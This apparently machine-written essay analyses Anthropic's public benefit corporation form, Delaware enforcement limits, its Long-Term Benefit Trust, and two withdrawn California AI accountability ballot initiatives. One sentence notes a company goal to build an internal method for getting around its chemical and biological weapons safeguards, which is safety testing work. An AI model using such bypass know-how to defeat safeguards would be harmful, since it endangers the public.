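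*An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by the law professor J. Haskell Murray, found that fewer than a tenth of the benefit corporations it examined in several states had produced the reports they were required to. Most benefit corporations at the time were small and new, so this is a poor guide to how a company of Anthropic's size would behave, but it suggests that a reporting duty is easy to ignore when nobody enforces it. The statements Delaware requires are harder to study, because a PBC has to show them only to its stockholders.

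### Who can sue, and how much stock they need

Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but that doesn't give anyone the right to sue. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Section 367 allows only stockholders with a minimum holding to sue over the balancing duty, so a regulator that owns no shares can't. A state's pension fund could sue if it owned enough stock, even though the state's attorney general couldn't. A state can still sue a PBC under other laws, for example if the company misleads the public about its safety work.

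In a private company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Open Casebook points out that stockholders of an ordinary corporation face no such minimum when they bring a derivative suit, a suit on the company's behalf. Delaware has therefore given PBC directors an extra duty that is harder to enforce than their other duties.

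The 2% rule prevents almost every stockholder from suing alone when a private company is very valuable. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) notes that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders appeared to own slightly less than 2% of it in February 2026, when investors valued it at $380 billion. A co-founder with $7 billion of stock would have had to find another stockholder to sue with. When Anthropic filed for its initial public offering, it was worth $965 billion, according to the investment site Inter Capital, and the threshold had risen to about $19 billion.

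| Company | Value | Smallest stake that can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Tamarack, private (hypothetical value) | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Anthropic, private, February 2026 | $380 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Anthropic, private, on filing for its IPO | $965 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic, listed, November 2026 | $1.3 trillion | $2 million |
| A small listed PBC (hypothetical) | $60 million | $1.2 million |

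Anthropic's listing greatly lowered the threshold. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day on the Nasdaq (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so a stockholder now needs only about 20,600 shares to meet it. At the company's $1.3 trillion valuation that day (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), a 2% stake would have been worth $26 billion.

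Huamani's figure for the same day was $1.75 trillion, perhaps because it included shares that employees and others had not yet received. The difference doesn't affect the threshold, because $2 million is less than 2% of any company worth more than $100 million.

Many investors could meet this condition. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and pension funds and early employees often hold much more than $2 million of a company's stock. But Delaware's general rule for derivative suits, which also applies to PBCs, requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the challenged decision, so a critic can't buy shares today to sue over an old one.

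The stockholders who qualify may not want what the public wants. The balancing duty also covers stockholders' financial interests, so a stockholder could just as well complain that the directors had given up too much profit. Fried and Reiter expect that a stockholder who sued on behalf of the mission would face difficulties. Legal scholars have long described the duty as untested in court, and a ruling that a board had balanced badly would be new. Until a court issues one, it will be hard to tell how extreme a decision must be to count as a breach.

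### How a company can drop the promise

Delaware used to make it harder for a PBC to abandon its form. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still contained a section on the votes needed for certain amendments and mergers. A PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting shares to remove its public benefit. When an ordinary corporation became a PBC, stockholders who objected could have appraisal rights, meaning they could demand that the company buy their shares at a price a court considered fair.

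The state removed these special rules in 2020. A PBC can now leave the form the same way it makes most other changes to its charter. The board proposes an amendment and a majority of the voting shares approves it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The change also made it easier to become a PBC, so it may have produced more PBCs whose promises are less durable.

Anthropic's founders, with 50.1% of the votes, might be able to supply the whole majority needed to remove the company's public benefit. If removal counts as a matter for stockholders generally, and no other charter provision prevents it, the outside investors could not block it even if they all voted against it.

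It is unclear whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could stop the company from giving up its public benefit corporation form. Fried and Reiter studied the charter in force before the IPO, but their paper is inconsistent. The text gives the trust no veto over a change to the public benefit, while a table lists one. In its S-1 registration statement, Anthropic says only that the trust's stock has no vote on general stockholder matters beyond its power over directors. This matters to legislators because a duty tied to the legal form would end when the company left that form.

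### Anthropic's trust and its limits

Since the PBC form leaves so much to the directors' judgment, who chooses them matters a great deal. Anthropic says it created the trust to help ensure that it balances its goals responsibly. The trustees are supposed to be independent experts in subjects such as AI safety and national security. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined them.

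The S-1 says that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the board, but that authority has an important limit. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other stockholders, among whom the founders have a majority of the votes, elect another three. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

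The trustees can therefore count on replacing only three of the seven directors, one short of a majority. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot determine the everyday decisions of the directors or managers. Their recourse in a disagreement is to replace directors, and he warned that they might not have the power to replace a majority. Nasdaq's rules don't help much either, because Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and so doesn't need a nominating committee of independent directors.

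Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, reads the document in much the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. He also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees would presumably take part through a class of stock that the S-1 creates for them, which votes only on limited matters. He thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance, but not like an AI safety body.

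The trust's power was limited before the IPO too. It could appoint four of the seven directors, or 57% of the board, but some decisions could require either 61% of the directors or the agreement of a particular director whom investors had chosen. A large enough majority of stockholders could also rewrite the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's outside lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described this power as "a kind of failsafe" and the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". They did not disclose the required majority but said it would grow over time.

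The people who can enforce the trust's terms are also insiders. The trust is noncharitable, and its terms allow enforcement by groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. At OpenAI, by contrast, two attorneys general can act on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries.

### Whether mission guardians work

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, call the stockholders' power to rewrite the trust a "kill switch" and think investors were right to want one. They know of only three companies that have taken investors' money and then let self-appointed people override those investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

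The usual criticism of these people, whom Fried and Reiter call guardians, is that they will do too little because founders, investors and employees with stock all push for profit. Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard Law School, made this argument about OpenAI in 2023. Fried and Reiter quote his view that "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". They agree this can happen but think guardians may also do too much.

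The main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever then faced boycotts and lawsuits, and several US states sold its securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli business everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the board's wishes.

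Something similar happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors fired Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety. Fried and Reiter recount that 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave in. Altman returned, most of the directors left, and some of the researchers best known for caring about safety later founded competitors. OpenAI may have ended up less safe than if the directors had done nothing.

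Two bad episodes at two companies are weak evidence, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper. It is hard to know whether OpenAI's board had too much power or used it badly. But the OpenAI episode shows that legal control may achieve little when almost all the staff can quit, and a legislator who strengthened directors' duties would face the same problem.

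Fried and Reiter also doubt that many companies will choose to install guardians, and they expect little social benefit if only one or two do, because rivals without guardians can take up any profitable but dangerous project those companies abandon. The same objection applies to any safety duty that binds PBCs but not ordinary corporations.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch also makes it harder for guardians to protect society. But they argue that stockholders are unlikely to use the switch when humanity is really in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism and government intervention. This is plausible if everyone can see the danger, but less reassuring when the danger is uncertain and the drawbacks of caution are obvious, which is probably the more common situation in AI development.

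### How Anthropic reports on its public benefit

Anthropic tells the public more than Delaware requires. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is free to read, and the company has promised to publish one every year. The report assesses progress under five headings, each describing an ambitious outcome, such as "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", and ends with a commentary by the trust.

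It is hard to judge a company by outcomes like these. Anthropic could do excellent work without solving AI safety, or another laboratory could solve it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, acknowledges in the foreword that the company needs other people, organisations and governments to reach some of its goals.

Her examples of progress include Claude's work for teams responding to Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found with Claude. These are real benefits, but one would hope for the same from any good AI product, and Google could probably compile a similar list. None of them shows Anthropic giving up profit for the public's sake, which is when a duty to balance would make a difference.

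Anthropic has also announced a plan that would come at its stockholders' expense. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. At a value of $1.3 trillion, the initial 5% would be worth $65 billion. In the same announcement, Anthropic says it does most of its other work for the mission inside the company because that work also has commercial value.

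The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. Anthropic says this will let it switch between different kinds of giving. It probably also means the shares will not become charitable assets, so an attorney general could not require Anthropic to use them as it promised. Even a generous fund would not replace the need for careful decisions about which models to build and release.

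Stock-market rules may do as much for transparency as the PBC form does. Gadinis expects the public to learn much more about Anthropic now that it has listed shares, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. Google and Microsoft, which are ordinary corporations, face the same pressure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, is less optimistic about what companies will choose to measure. She told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about public benefit.

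### The pause commitments of February 2026

Kreps thinks the real test of a PBC comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic arguably faced such a test in February 2026. Until then, its policy was to pause work on a model if it could classify the model as dangerous. On 24 February The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Fried and Reiter, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

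Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition. Judging by the condition itself, the reasoning is that if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a pause would hurt Anthropic a lot and might protect nobody. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic takes a similar position in its S-1. It is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. On his reading, Anthropic also claims in the S-1 that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

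Critics saw this as Anthropic racing towards what it warns about. In November 2026, shortly before the listing, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the dropped commitments. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

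Anthropic and its critics disagree about what is good for humanity, and Delaware's statute doesn't resolve that disagreement. It only required the directors to make an informed and disinterested decision that some sensible person could approve. Many sensible people accept the argument that rivals will build the technology anyway. The statute would also have protected the board's decision if it had kept the commitments and lost customers as a result.

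Nobody outside the company was in a good position to object. The commitments were in a policy rather than the charter, so Anthropic could drop them without a stockholder vote. The trust already had the right to choose most of the board, but the trustees did not prevent the change. Twelve days before the change, Anthropic had announced a funding round that valued it at $380 billion, so stockholders would have needed to own about $7.6 billion of stock together to sue over the balancing duty. The threshold has since fallen to $2 million, but only people who already owned stock in February could bring a derivative suit over the decision to drop the commitments.

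The charter may have had influence that outsiders can't see, for example by leading the directors to reject an even weaker policy. Anthropic's safety policy now includes dated public goals, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives those the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method of finding ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic recorded the goal as complete in October 2026.

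Goals like this are far more specific than the charter's promise to humanity, and outsiders can at least see whether the company says it has met them. But Anthropic can revise them, as it revised the pause commitments, and Delaware's PBC provisions don't specifically require it to keep them.

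## California's 2025–26 proposal to regulate public benefit AI companies

Initiative 25-0033 would have let a state commission judge whether AI companies were keeping promises like Anthropic's. Alexander Oldham, a resident of Point Richmond in the San Francisco Bay Area, filed it on 1 December 2025 as the "California Public Benefit AI Accountability Act", as Wolffe reported in *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*. The proposed statute would have gone to the state's voters if enough of them had signed a petition. On the same day Oldham filed a second measure, 25-0034, which would have set different rules for large AI companies, whatever their legal form.

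### What the commission could have done

The commission would have had seven appointed members and sat within the California Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the department could have used the commission's powers until the commission was fully operational. If the measure covered OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had negotiated an agreement with the company, would have gained direct power to regulate it.

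Every covered company would have had to submit a public benefit plan for the commission's approval. The plan would have had to explain how the company would honour its stated commitments to the public, keep its AI systems safe and under human oversight, and address concerns about governance and concentrated power. The California Attorney General also listed a duty to assist workers displaced by AI. Delaware's PBC statute contains no similar duty, and California's would apparently have applied even to a company whose charter never mentioned workers.

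The proposal would have let a commission, rather than a company's own board, decide what the company's promise meant. The board of a Delaware PBC chooses its own objectives and then assesses itself in a statement to stockholders. Under 25-0033, Tamarack's board would have had to persuade the seven outsiders on the commission that its plan amounted to "safe AI for the benefit of all". It might have offered free access for university chemists and a safety team of 30 people, but "the benefit of all" is so vague that the commission would have had almost no basis for deciding whether that was enough.

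Oldham's draft dealt with this difficulty partly by requiring the commission to evaluate the companies' plans against one another and to hold an annual public competition for better ways of meeting the same objectives. If a group of economists had won with a cheaper scheme for retraining displaced workers, the commission could have asked Tamarack why its own scheme cost more. The official descriptions leave unclear whether the commission could have made Tamarack adopt the winning idea. Comparison also works badly with few plans, and the Legislative Analyst's Office expected the measure to reach only "a narrow category of large AI companies". If that meant OpenAI and Anthropic, the commission would mostly have compared their two plans with each other.

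The proposal also required a company to get the commission's approval before "substantially expanding AI system capabilities", in the Attorney General's words. This was probably the proposal's strongest safety power. It went well beyond the 2025 agreements with OpenAI, under which a committee of OpenAI's own nonprofit decides whether to halt a release.

It would also have been hard to apply. Developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training, so its capabilities may already have expanded before anyone could seek approval. A drafter can avoid this problem by using a measurable proxy such as computing power, as SB 53 does. Neither official description of 25-0033 includes a measure of "substantially", even though a wilful expansion without approval could have been a felony.

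The commission could also have overseen some governance practices and major financial transactions, audited companies, and issued binding directives and emergency orders. According to CalMatters (2026), it could have shut down AI models. Its authority over transactions might have given it a say in deals like OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, which critics had to ask Bonta to investigate after it was made.

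The commission's most radical power may have been to ensure that companies "use assets for stated public benefit", a power the Attorney General's summary mentions only briefly. Existing law already requires more or less this of nonprofits, but a PBC's directors also have to weigh their stockholders' returns. If the commission could have directed all of a PBC's assets to the public benefit, the directors could no longer have taken those returns into account, and the company would have become something close to a charity with stockholders. On a narrower reading, the commission could only have stopped a company from spending in ways that contradicted its approved plan.

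Finally, "a broad group of individuals" could have sued over violations and won damages between a minimum and maximum set by the measure. Members of the public generally can't enforce a charity's purpose or a PBC's balancing duty, but under 25-0033 a person with no stake in the company might have been able to sue. That would have filled the gap in enforcement but exposed covered companies to the flood of lawsuits that charity law tries to prevent.

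### What it would have cost a company

Larkspur, an invented PBC, has worldwide revenue of $40 billion, of which $6 billion comes from California. It meets every test for coverage.

To fund its work, the commission could have charged each covered company an annual assessment of 1 to 2% of its California gross revenue. Larkspur would have owed $60 million to $120 million a year even if it never broke a rule. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the commission and related enforcement would cost the state "tens of millions of dollars annually", so Larkspur alone might have covered the whole cost at the lowest rate. The office's review mentions no dollar cap on the assessment.

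Civil penalties started at 5% of annual gross revenue. For Larkspur, the first penalty would have been $2 billion if it was based on worldwide revenue, or $300 million if it was based only on California revenue. The Legislative Analyst's Office specified "California gross revenue" for the assessment but only "annual gross revenue" for the penalties, which suggests that the penalties were based on worldwide revenue.

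The penalty could then rise to 100% of annual gross revenue if the company left the violation uncured for long enough. For Larkspur, that is $40 billion, and it has to pay its staff and computing bills out of the same revenue. Hardly any company could pay such a fine and carry on as before, so the top penalty was in effect a threat to close the company. Even the first penalty is far larger than any in the law that Bonta later used against OpenAI. At the $2,500 per violation he is seeking from each defendant, a court would have to find 800,000 violations to match the first penalty of $2 billion.

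Individuals, including executives, could also owe up to $10 million each time they knowingly violated the measure or knowingly caused or permitted a violation. If Larkspur's chief executive and two colleagues approved an expansion without the permission they knew it needed, they could have owed $30 million between them, on top of the company's $2 billion.

Certain wilful misconduct, including obstructing an investigation, was a felony carrying up to five years in prison. The fine was up to $10 million or twice the financial gain from the misconduct. An executive whose shares gained $25 million from an unapproved launch could therefore be fined up to $50 million. Tying the fine to the gain is a sensible way to deter people who hold a lot of stock, since they might find a flat $10 million fine worth paying.

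### Which companies the measure covered

To be covered, a company had to meet all three of the Legislative Analyst's criteria: computing expenditure, connection to California and legal form. Google and Meta would have been exempt because of their legal form, however much they spent. The office did not give the spending threshold or explain how strong the connection to California had to be.

The Attorney General's summary is harder to apply to the real companies because the phrase "under California law" is ambiguous. If it applies to both PBCs and nonprofits, the summary excludes OpenAI Group and Anthropic. If it applies only to nonprofits, a PBC from any state would count, but the Delaware nonprofit that controls OpenAI would not.

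| Organisation | Legislative Analyst's criteria | Summary, if "under California law" qualifies both forms | Summary, if it qualifies only nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | Probably covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| OpenAI Foundation | Covered only if its subsidiary's computing counts as its own | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic | Probably covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
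| Google and Meta | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ai2 | Probably not, given its small budget and Seattle base | Not covered | Not covered |
| Tamarack | Depends on the spending threshold | Not covered | Depends on the spending threshold |

The middle reading is doubtful because, under it, the measure would have created a commission with no obvious company to regulate. The fiscal estimate in the same summary also counts against this reading. It put the state's costs at tens of millions of dollars, which companies subject to the measure were to pay. To raise $30 million at a rate of 1 to 2%, those companies would need $1.5 billion to $3 billion of California revenue. Few AI developers that are PBCs or nonprofits could have that much, apart from OpenAI and Anthropic.

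However, the Attorney General's office knew where OpenAI was incorporated. According to *Too Much Chatter?*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, attorneys general had called OpenAI a Delaware nonprofit with California headquarters in an earlier letter about the restructuring. The office may have used "under California law" loosely, or it may have followed a limit in Oldham's draft. In either case, a court would have started from the wording of the statute and used the office's summary, at most, as evidence of what voters thought they were approving.

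CalMatters described the coverage differently, grouping 25-0033 with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity's initiative as two proposals aimed at nonprofits that convert to for-profit companies. On that description, OpenAI is the obvious target, and the measure might not have covered Anthropic, which was never a nonprofit. The Legislative Analyst's criteria do not mention conversion. That account is probably the better guide to whether the measure would have covered Anthropic, because the office's job was to analyse the measure for voters.

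According to the official descriptions, the measure exempted ordinary corporations and applied only to companies with some connection to California. The descriptions do not make clear whether it covered companies chartered in Delaware. If it did not, it would have excluded the two best-known public benefit AI companies and regulated few others. It is also unclear whether a company could have avoided regulation by changing its legal form.

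### The companion measure for large AI companies

Oldham's other measure was based on harm rather than on developers' promises. His *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), as amended in January 2026, states the principle that "those who cause harm bear the cost of that harm". Oldham compares this to environmental law, which makes polluters pay, and to workers' compensation. He lists five kinds of harm: lost jobs, safety risks, loss of human control over AI, threats to democracy, and concentration of power. A worker who loses a job to an AI system is no better off if the developer's charter mentions benefiting humanity, so this principle is no reason to treat Anthropic differently from Google.

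The measure applied to a company that passed three tests. The first was about location. The company had to do most of its frontier AI research in California, or have at least 100 people there working mainly on frontier AI. The second was about scale, and a company had to meet at least two of these six conditions:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
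- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products or services
- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- more than 500 AI employees worldwide

The third test was capability. The commission was to set a threshold at which AI systems posed a material risk of the five harms, and update it at least once a year. Until it set one, a system would count if it had used more than 10^26 operations in training, could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help, or had passed the professional examinations in three of five fields, including law, medicine and accounting.

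Tamarack would have passed the first test because its offices are in Oakland, and the third because it trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. That amount of computation also meets one of the conditions on scale. Its $5 billion valuation and $300 million revenue are too low for two of the others, so its coverage might have depended on whether it had raised more than $1 billion. These results would be the same if Tamarack's stockholders removed the public benefit from its charter.

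Using these definitions to fill the gaps in 25-0033 would be a mistake. The measures share an author and a seven-member commission, but the Legislative Analyst's reviews show that their penalties, funding and powers differ.

One main difference is how the commission could control new capabilities. Under 25-0034, each company would write a protection plan covering the five harms. The commission would certify companies whose plans met "demonstrated best practices", meaning feasible measures that at least one frontier company had already implemented. A certified company could expand its systems' capabilities after giving 14 days' notice. An uncertified company would have to give 45 days' notice, and could go ahead with the expansion if the commission missed its deadline.

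Suppose Larkspur is uncertified and wants to release a model that is much better at biology, but the commission thinks the safeguards against biological weapons are too weak. The commission could delay the release for up to 180 days, but only if a certified company of similar size had shown that better safeguards were feasible, and only if the delay was necessary to stop Larkspur from getting ahead of more careful competitors. Larkspur could end the delay sooner by fixing the problem.

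This is a clever answer to the worry that regulation punishes the most careful developer, because that developer gets the fast route. But the commission could normally demand only what some company was already doing, and Oldham expressly barred it from delaying every company at once. Its ordinary delay power would therefore have been useless if all the developers had the same inadequate safeguard. The commission could have created a high-risk category that needed its approval, but the text does not make clear how that would fit with the ban on delaying the whole industry.

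The commission could also issue an immediate emergency order if it had substantial evidence that a catastrophe threatened, that people were about to lose control of an AI system, or that someone was bypassing mandatory safeguards. The order lasted 14 days and could be extended by up to 60 more after a hearing. Such an order could have addressed an event like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, provided the commission had found out in time.

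One interim sign of an expansion was an improvement of at least 20% on any of four named benchmarks, among them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The best models already scored too high on these to improve by 20%. However, the commission could have replaced the benchmarks, and most new models would still have counted as expansions under other signs, such as the amount of computing.

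Oldham also limited the measure's reach outside California. A company could comply by applying safeguards only to users in California. The commission generally could not demand changes to a model's training unless the training took place in the state, and developers do much of their training in data centres elsewhere. These limits presumably made the measure easier to defend in court, but where a model is trained does not affect how dangerous it is.

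The bills would have been smaller too. This is what each measure could have cost Larkspur.

| | 25-0033 | 25-0034 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual assessment | $60 million to $120 million | $20 million at most |
| Penalty for a serious violation | $2 billion at first, if based on worldwide revenue | Up to $300 million, for defying a delay order for three months |
| Penalty if it continued for a year | Possibly as much as $40 billion | Up to $1.2 billion |
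| Executives' civil liability | Up to $10 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation, plus their pay for the period |
| Longest prison sentence | Five years | Six years |
| Private lawsuits | Damages | Court orders, after 30 days' notice to fix the problem |

The assessment under 25-0034 could not exceed 0.5% of a company's California revenue. For Larkspur, that is $30 million, but a separate cap lowered the maximum to $20 million. The penalty for defying a delay or emergency order was up to 20% of California revenue during the violation. If Larkspur defied an order for three months, the penalty could reach $300 million, based on $1.5 billion in revenue over that period.

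The Legislative Analyst's Office, in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), also expected this commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, but many more companies would have shared that cost. This may partly explain the gap in assessments, but the gap in penalties is harder to explain that way. If both measures had passed and covered Larkspur, two commissions would have regulated it, and it would have paid up to $140 million a year in assessments. An ordinary corporation of the same size, with an identical model, would have paid no more than $20 million.

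The mitigation rules are also more restrained than anything in the official accounts of 25-0033. If call centres in Fresno dismissed 1,000 workers after adopting AI, the commission could charge Larkspur only for its own share of the losses, and only after finding, on substantial evidence, that Larkspur's systems or very similar ones had caused them. If Larkspur paid in advance for job losses that did not happen within three years, it would get a refund or credit. Courts could review whether the burden was proportionate without deferring to the commission.

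### How the proposal ended

Oldham could begin collecting signatures for both measures on 4 February 2026. Measure 25-0033 needed 546,651 signatures by 3 August, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). To reach the November 2026 ballot, he would have had to finish sooner, because officials had to verify the signatures by 25 June. Ballotpedia put the average cost per required signature in California at $15.08 in 2024. At that rate, collecting signatures for one measure would cost about $8.2 million.

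Even if voters had approved 25-0033, a child safety measure with more votes could have canceled it and prevented the creation of Oldham's commission. OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had each filed a measure on chatbots and children. As filed, both contained a clause that would cancel any other AI safety measure on the same ballot that received fewer votes.

Oldham did not reach that stage. OpenAI looked into who he was and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, according to the San Francisco news site SFist, which drew on reports in Politico and the New York Post. His mother was also friends with Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI, and had previously invested with him. OpenAI filed a complaint asking the Fair Political Practices Commission, California's political ethics regulator, to investigate Oldham's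 connections. It also questioned whether he had ties to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, whose own proposal would have let a state board reverse OpenAI's restructuring.

Oldham denied any coordination. He told Politico that he and his stepsister had not been close since his stepfather died 20 years earlier, that her job at Anthropic was "pure coincidence", and that he had never heard of the coalition. He had worked for his family's boat-chartering business and had no experience of political campaigns. He said he wrote both measures himself, using chatbots for help with the legal details, and wanted only to draw attention to the lack of accountability in AI. Anthropic said it had nothing to do with the measures and opposed them. It also objected to "what appears to be a personal attack on one of our employees".

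The family connection gave OpenAI a fair reason to ask questions, but the measures are poor evidence of a plot by Anthropic. Measure 25-0034 would almost certainly have covered Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The Legislative Analyst's criteria for 25-0033 also fit both companies, so Anthropic would have been paying for a commission with the power to block its models. The suspicion makes more sense if 25-0033 applied only to converted nonprofits, as CalMatters' description implies.

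Hackeling notified county election officials on 26 February that Oldham had withdrawn 25-0033, 22 days after he could start collecting signatures (*Withdrawal of 2010, Related to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A companion notice, *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (2026), announced the withdrawal of 25-0034. Oldham blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". Californians never voted on either measure, and no court ruled on whether the state could enforce them, so the withdrawal is weak evidence against a form-based duty. A proponent with no campaign, and apparently no money for one, would probably have failed to get any proposal on the ballot.

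## The argument for attaching duties to legal form, premise by premise

Oldham withdrew Initiative 25-0033 before defending it at length, and nobody seems to have published a complete argument for form-based duties. The version below is reconstructed from parts that appear in the initiative, in letters by former OpenAI employees and in the work of corporate law scholars.

1. A company that chooses to be a nonprofit or a PBC makes a public promise and gains from it.
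2. Existing law leaves that promise largely unenforced.
3. A state that grants a legal form may set the terms on which companies use it.
4. A public body can judge whether a company benefits humanity.
5. Duties on an organisation reach decisions that rules about products miss.

Some duties depend on fewer of these premises than others. A state that only wants companies to publish a yearly report doesn't need anyone who can judge what benefits humanity, but the commission in 25-0033 could hardly have worked unless it could judge that.

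### What a company gains from its promise

The public helps pay for charities. If a donor who pays tax at 35% gives a charity $10 million and deducts the gift, the donor's tax bill falls by $3.5 million, which other taxpayers in effect cover. The charity itself usually pays no income tax. In exchange, it has promised to use all its assets for its charitable purpose, so the public has a strong claim to see that promise kept.

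OpenAI's nonprofit form also helped it hire. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) credits the original nonprofit focus with attracting several leading researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, who became chief scientist.

Little of this applies to a PBC, which gets no tax relief and promises only to balance the public benefit against other interests. A critic of form-based duties can therefore argue that Anthropic, a PBC, owes the public nothing special because the public has given it nothing.

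A defender might reply that being a PBC earns a company trust. Gadinis makes a version of this point in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), describing Anthropic's trade as "trust and predictability". Its biggest customers are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers. He contrasts it with SpaceX, whose prospectus described an "Unhinged" voice mode for Grok. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) goes further and credits Anthropic's legal form with making safety "an obligation rather than just a marketing narrative". Delaware's statute doesn't support that reading, because a board can satisfy it by considering safety and then choosing profit. But if researchers read the form this way, some customers and recruits probably do too.

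No one knows how much of the trust comes from the legal form. Banks may buy Claude because it works well, and engineers may join Anthropic for the pay or because they admire its founders. Gadinis thinks the company's governance can protect its promise but cannot fulfil it alone.

The clearer gain is freedom from stockholders. On 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a Delaware court ruled for the first time on the duties of a PBC's directors. A private PBC had raised money from two existing investors on terms that would increase their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, partly because they thought the directors had not properly searched the market for a better deal.

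If an ordinary corporation sells control, its directors must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court decided that a PBC's directors have a different aim, which is to balance all three sets of interests, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. It dismissed the claims. (The three are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that also advised Anthropic on its share sale.)

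Before this decision, some scholars thought the PBC form nearly redundant. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, summarises their reasoning that courts already defer to an ordinary board's business judgment, so its directors can consider the public too. That is roughly true when the sacrifice of profit is small. Fried and Reiter write that managers of ordinary companies can get away with sacrificing profit if they do it modestly, subtly or occasionally, while a PBC's managers can do it openly and on a large scale. *Drakes Landing* also lets a PBC turn down the highest bidder.

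But a PBC's stockholders are the ones who lose by this freedom, and they can read the charter before they buy. It's hard to see why the company would owe the public anything for it. A PBC's gains are a good reason to require honesty about its promise, since people may have relied on it, but not a good reason to treat its property as charitable, as the commission might have done under one reading of 25-0033.

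### Whether the promise goes unenforced

In June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not sufficient to change this.

The signatories said the companies knew a lot about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell civil society. Employees could have disclosed those risks, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Whistleblower law gave them little protection because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that prohibit criticism, to let staff raise concerns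 anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who fired Altman in 2023, had come to a similar view. Time quoted their warning that self-regulation without external oversight "will end up unenforceable".

These signatories had seen OpenAI's unusual structure from the inside, and they did not think it would work without outside enforcement. But the letter is weak support for singling out companies with such structures, because it addressed advanced AI companies in general, and DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation. The letter is also partly out of date, since SB 53 now requires some of the public reporting that was missing in 2024.

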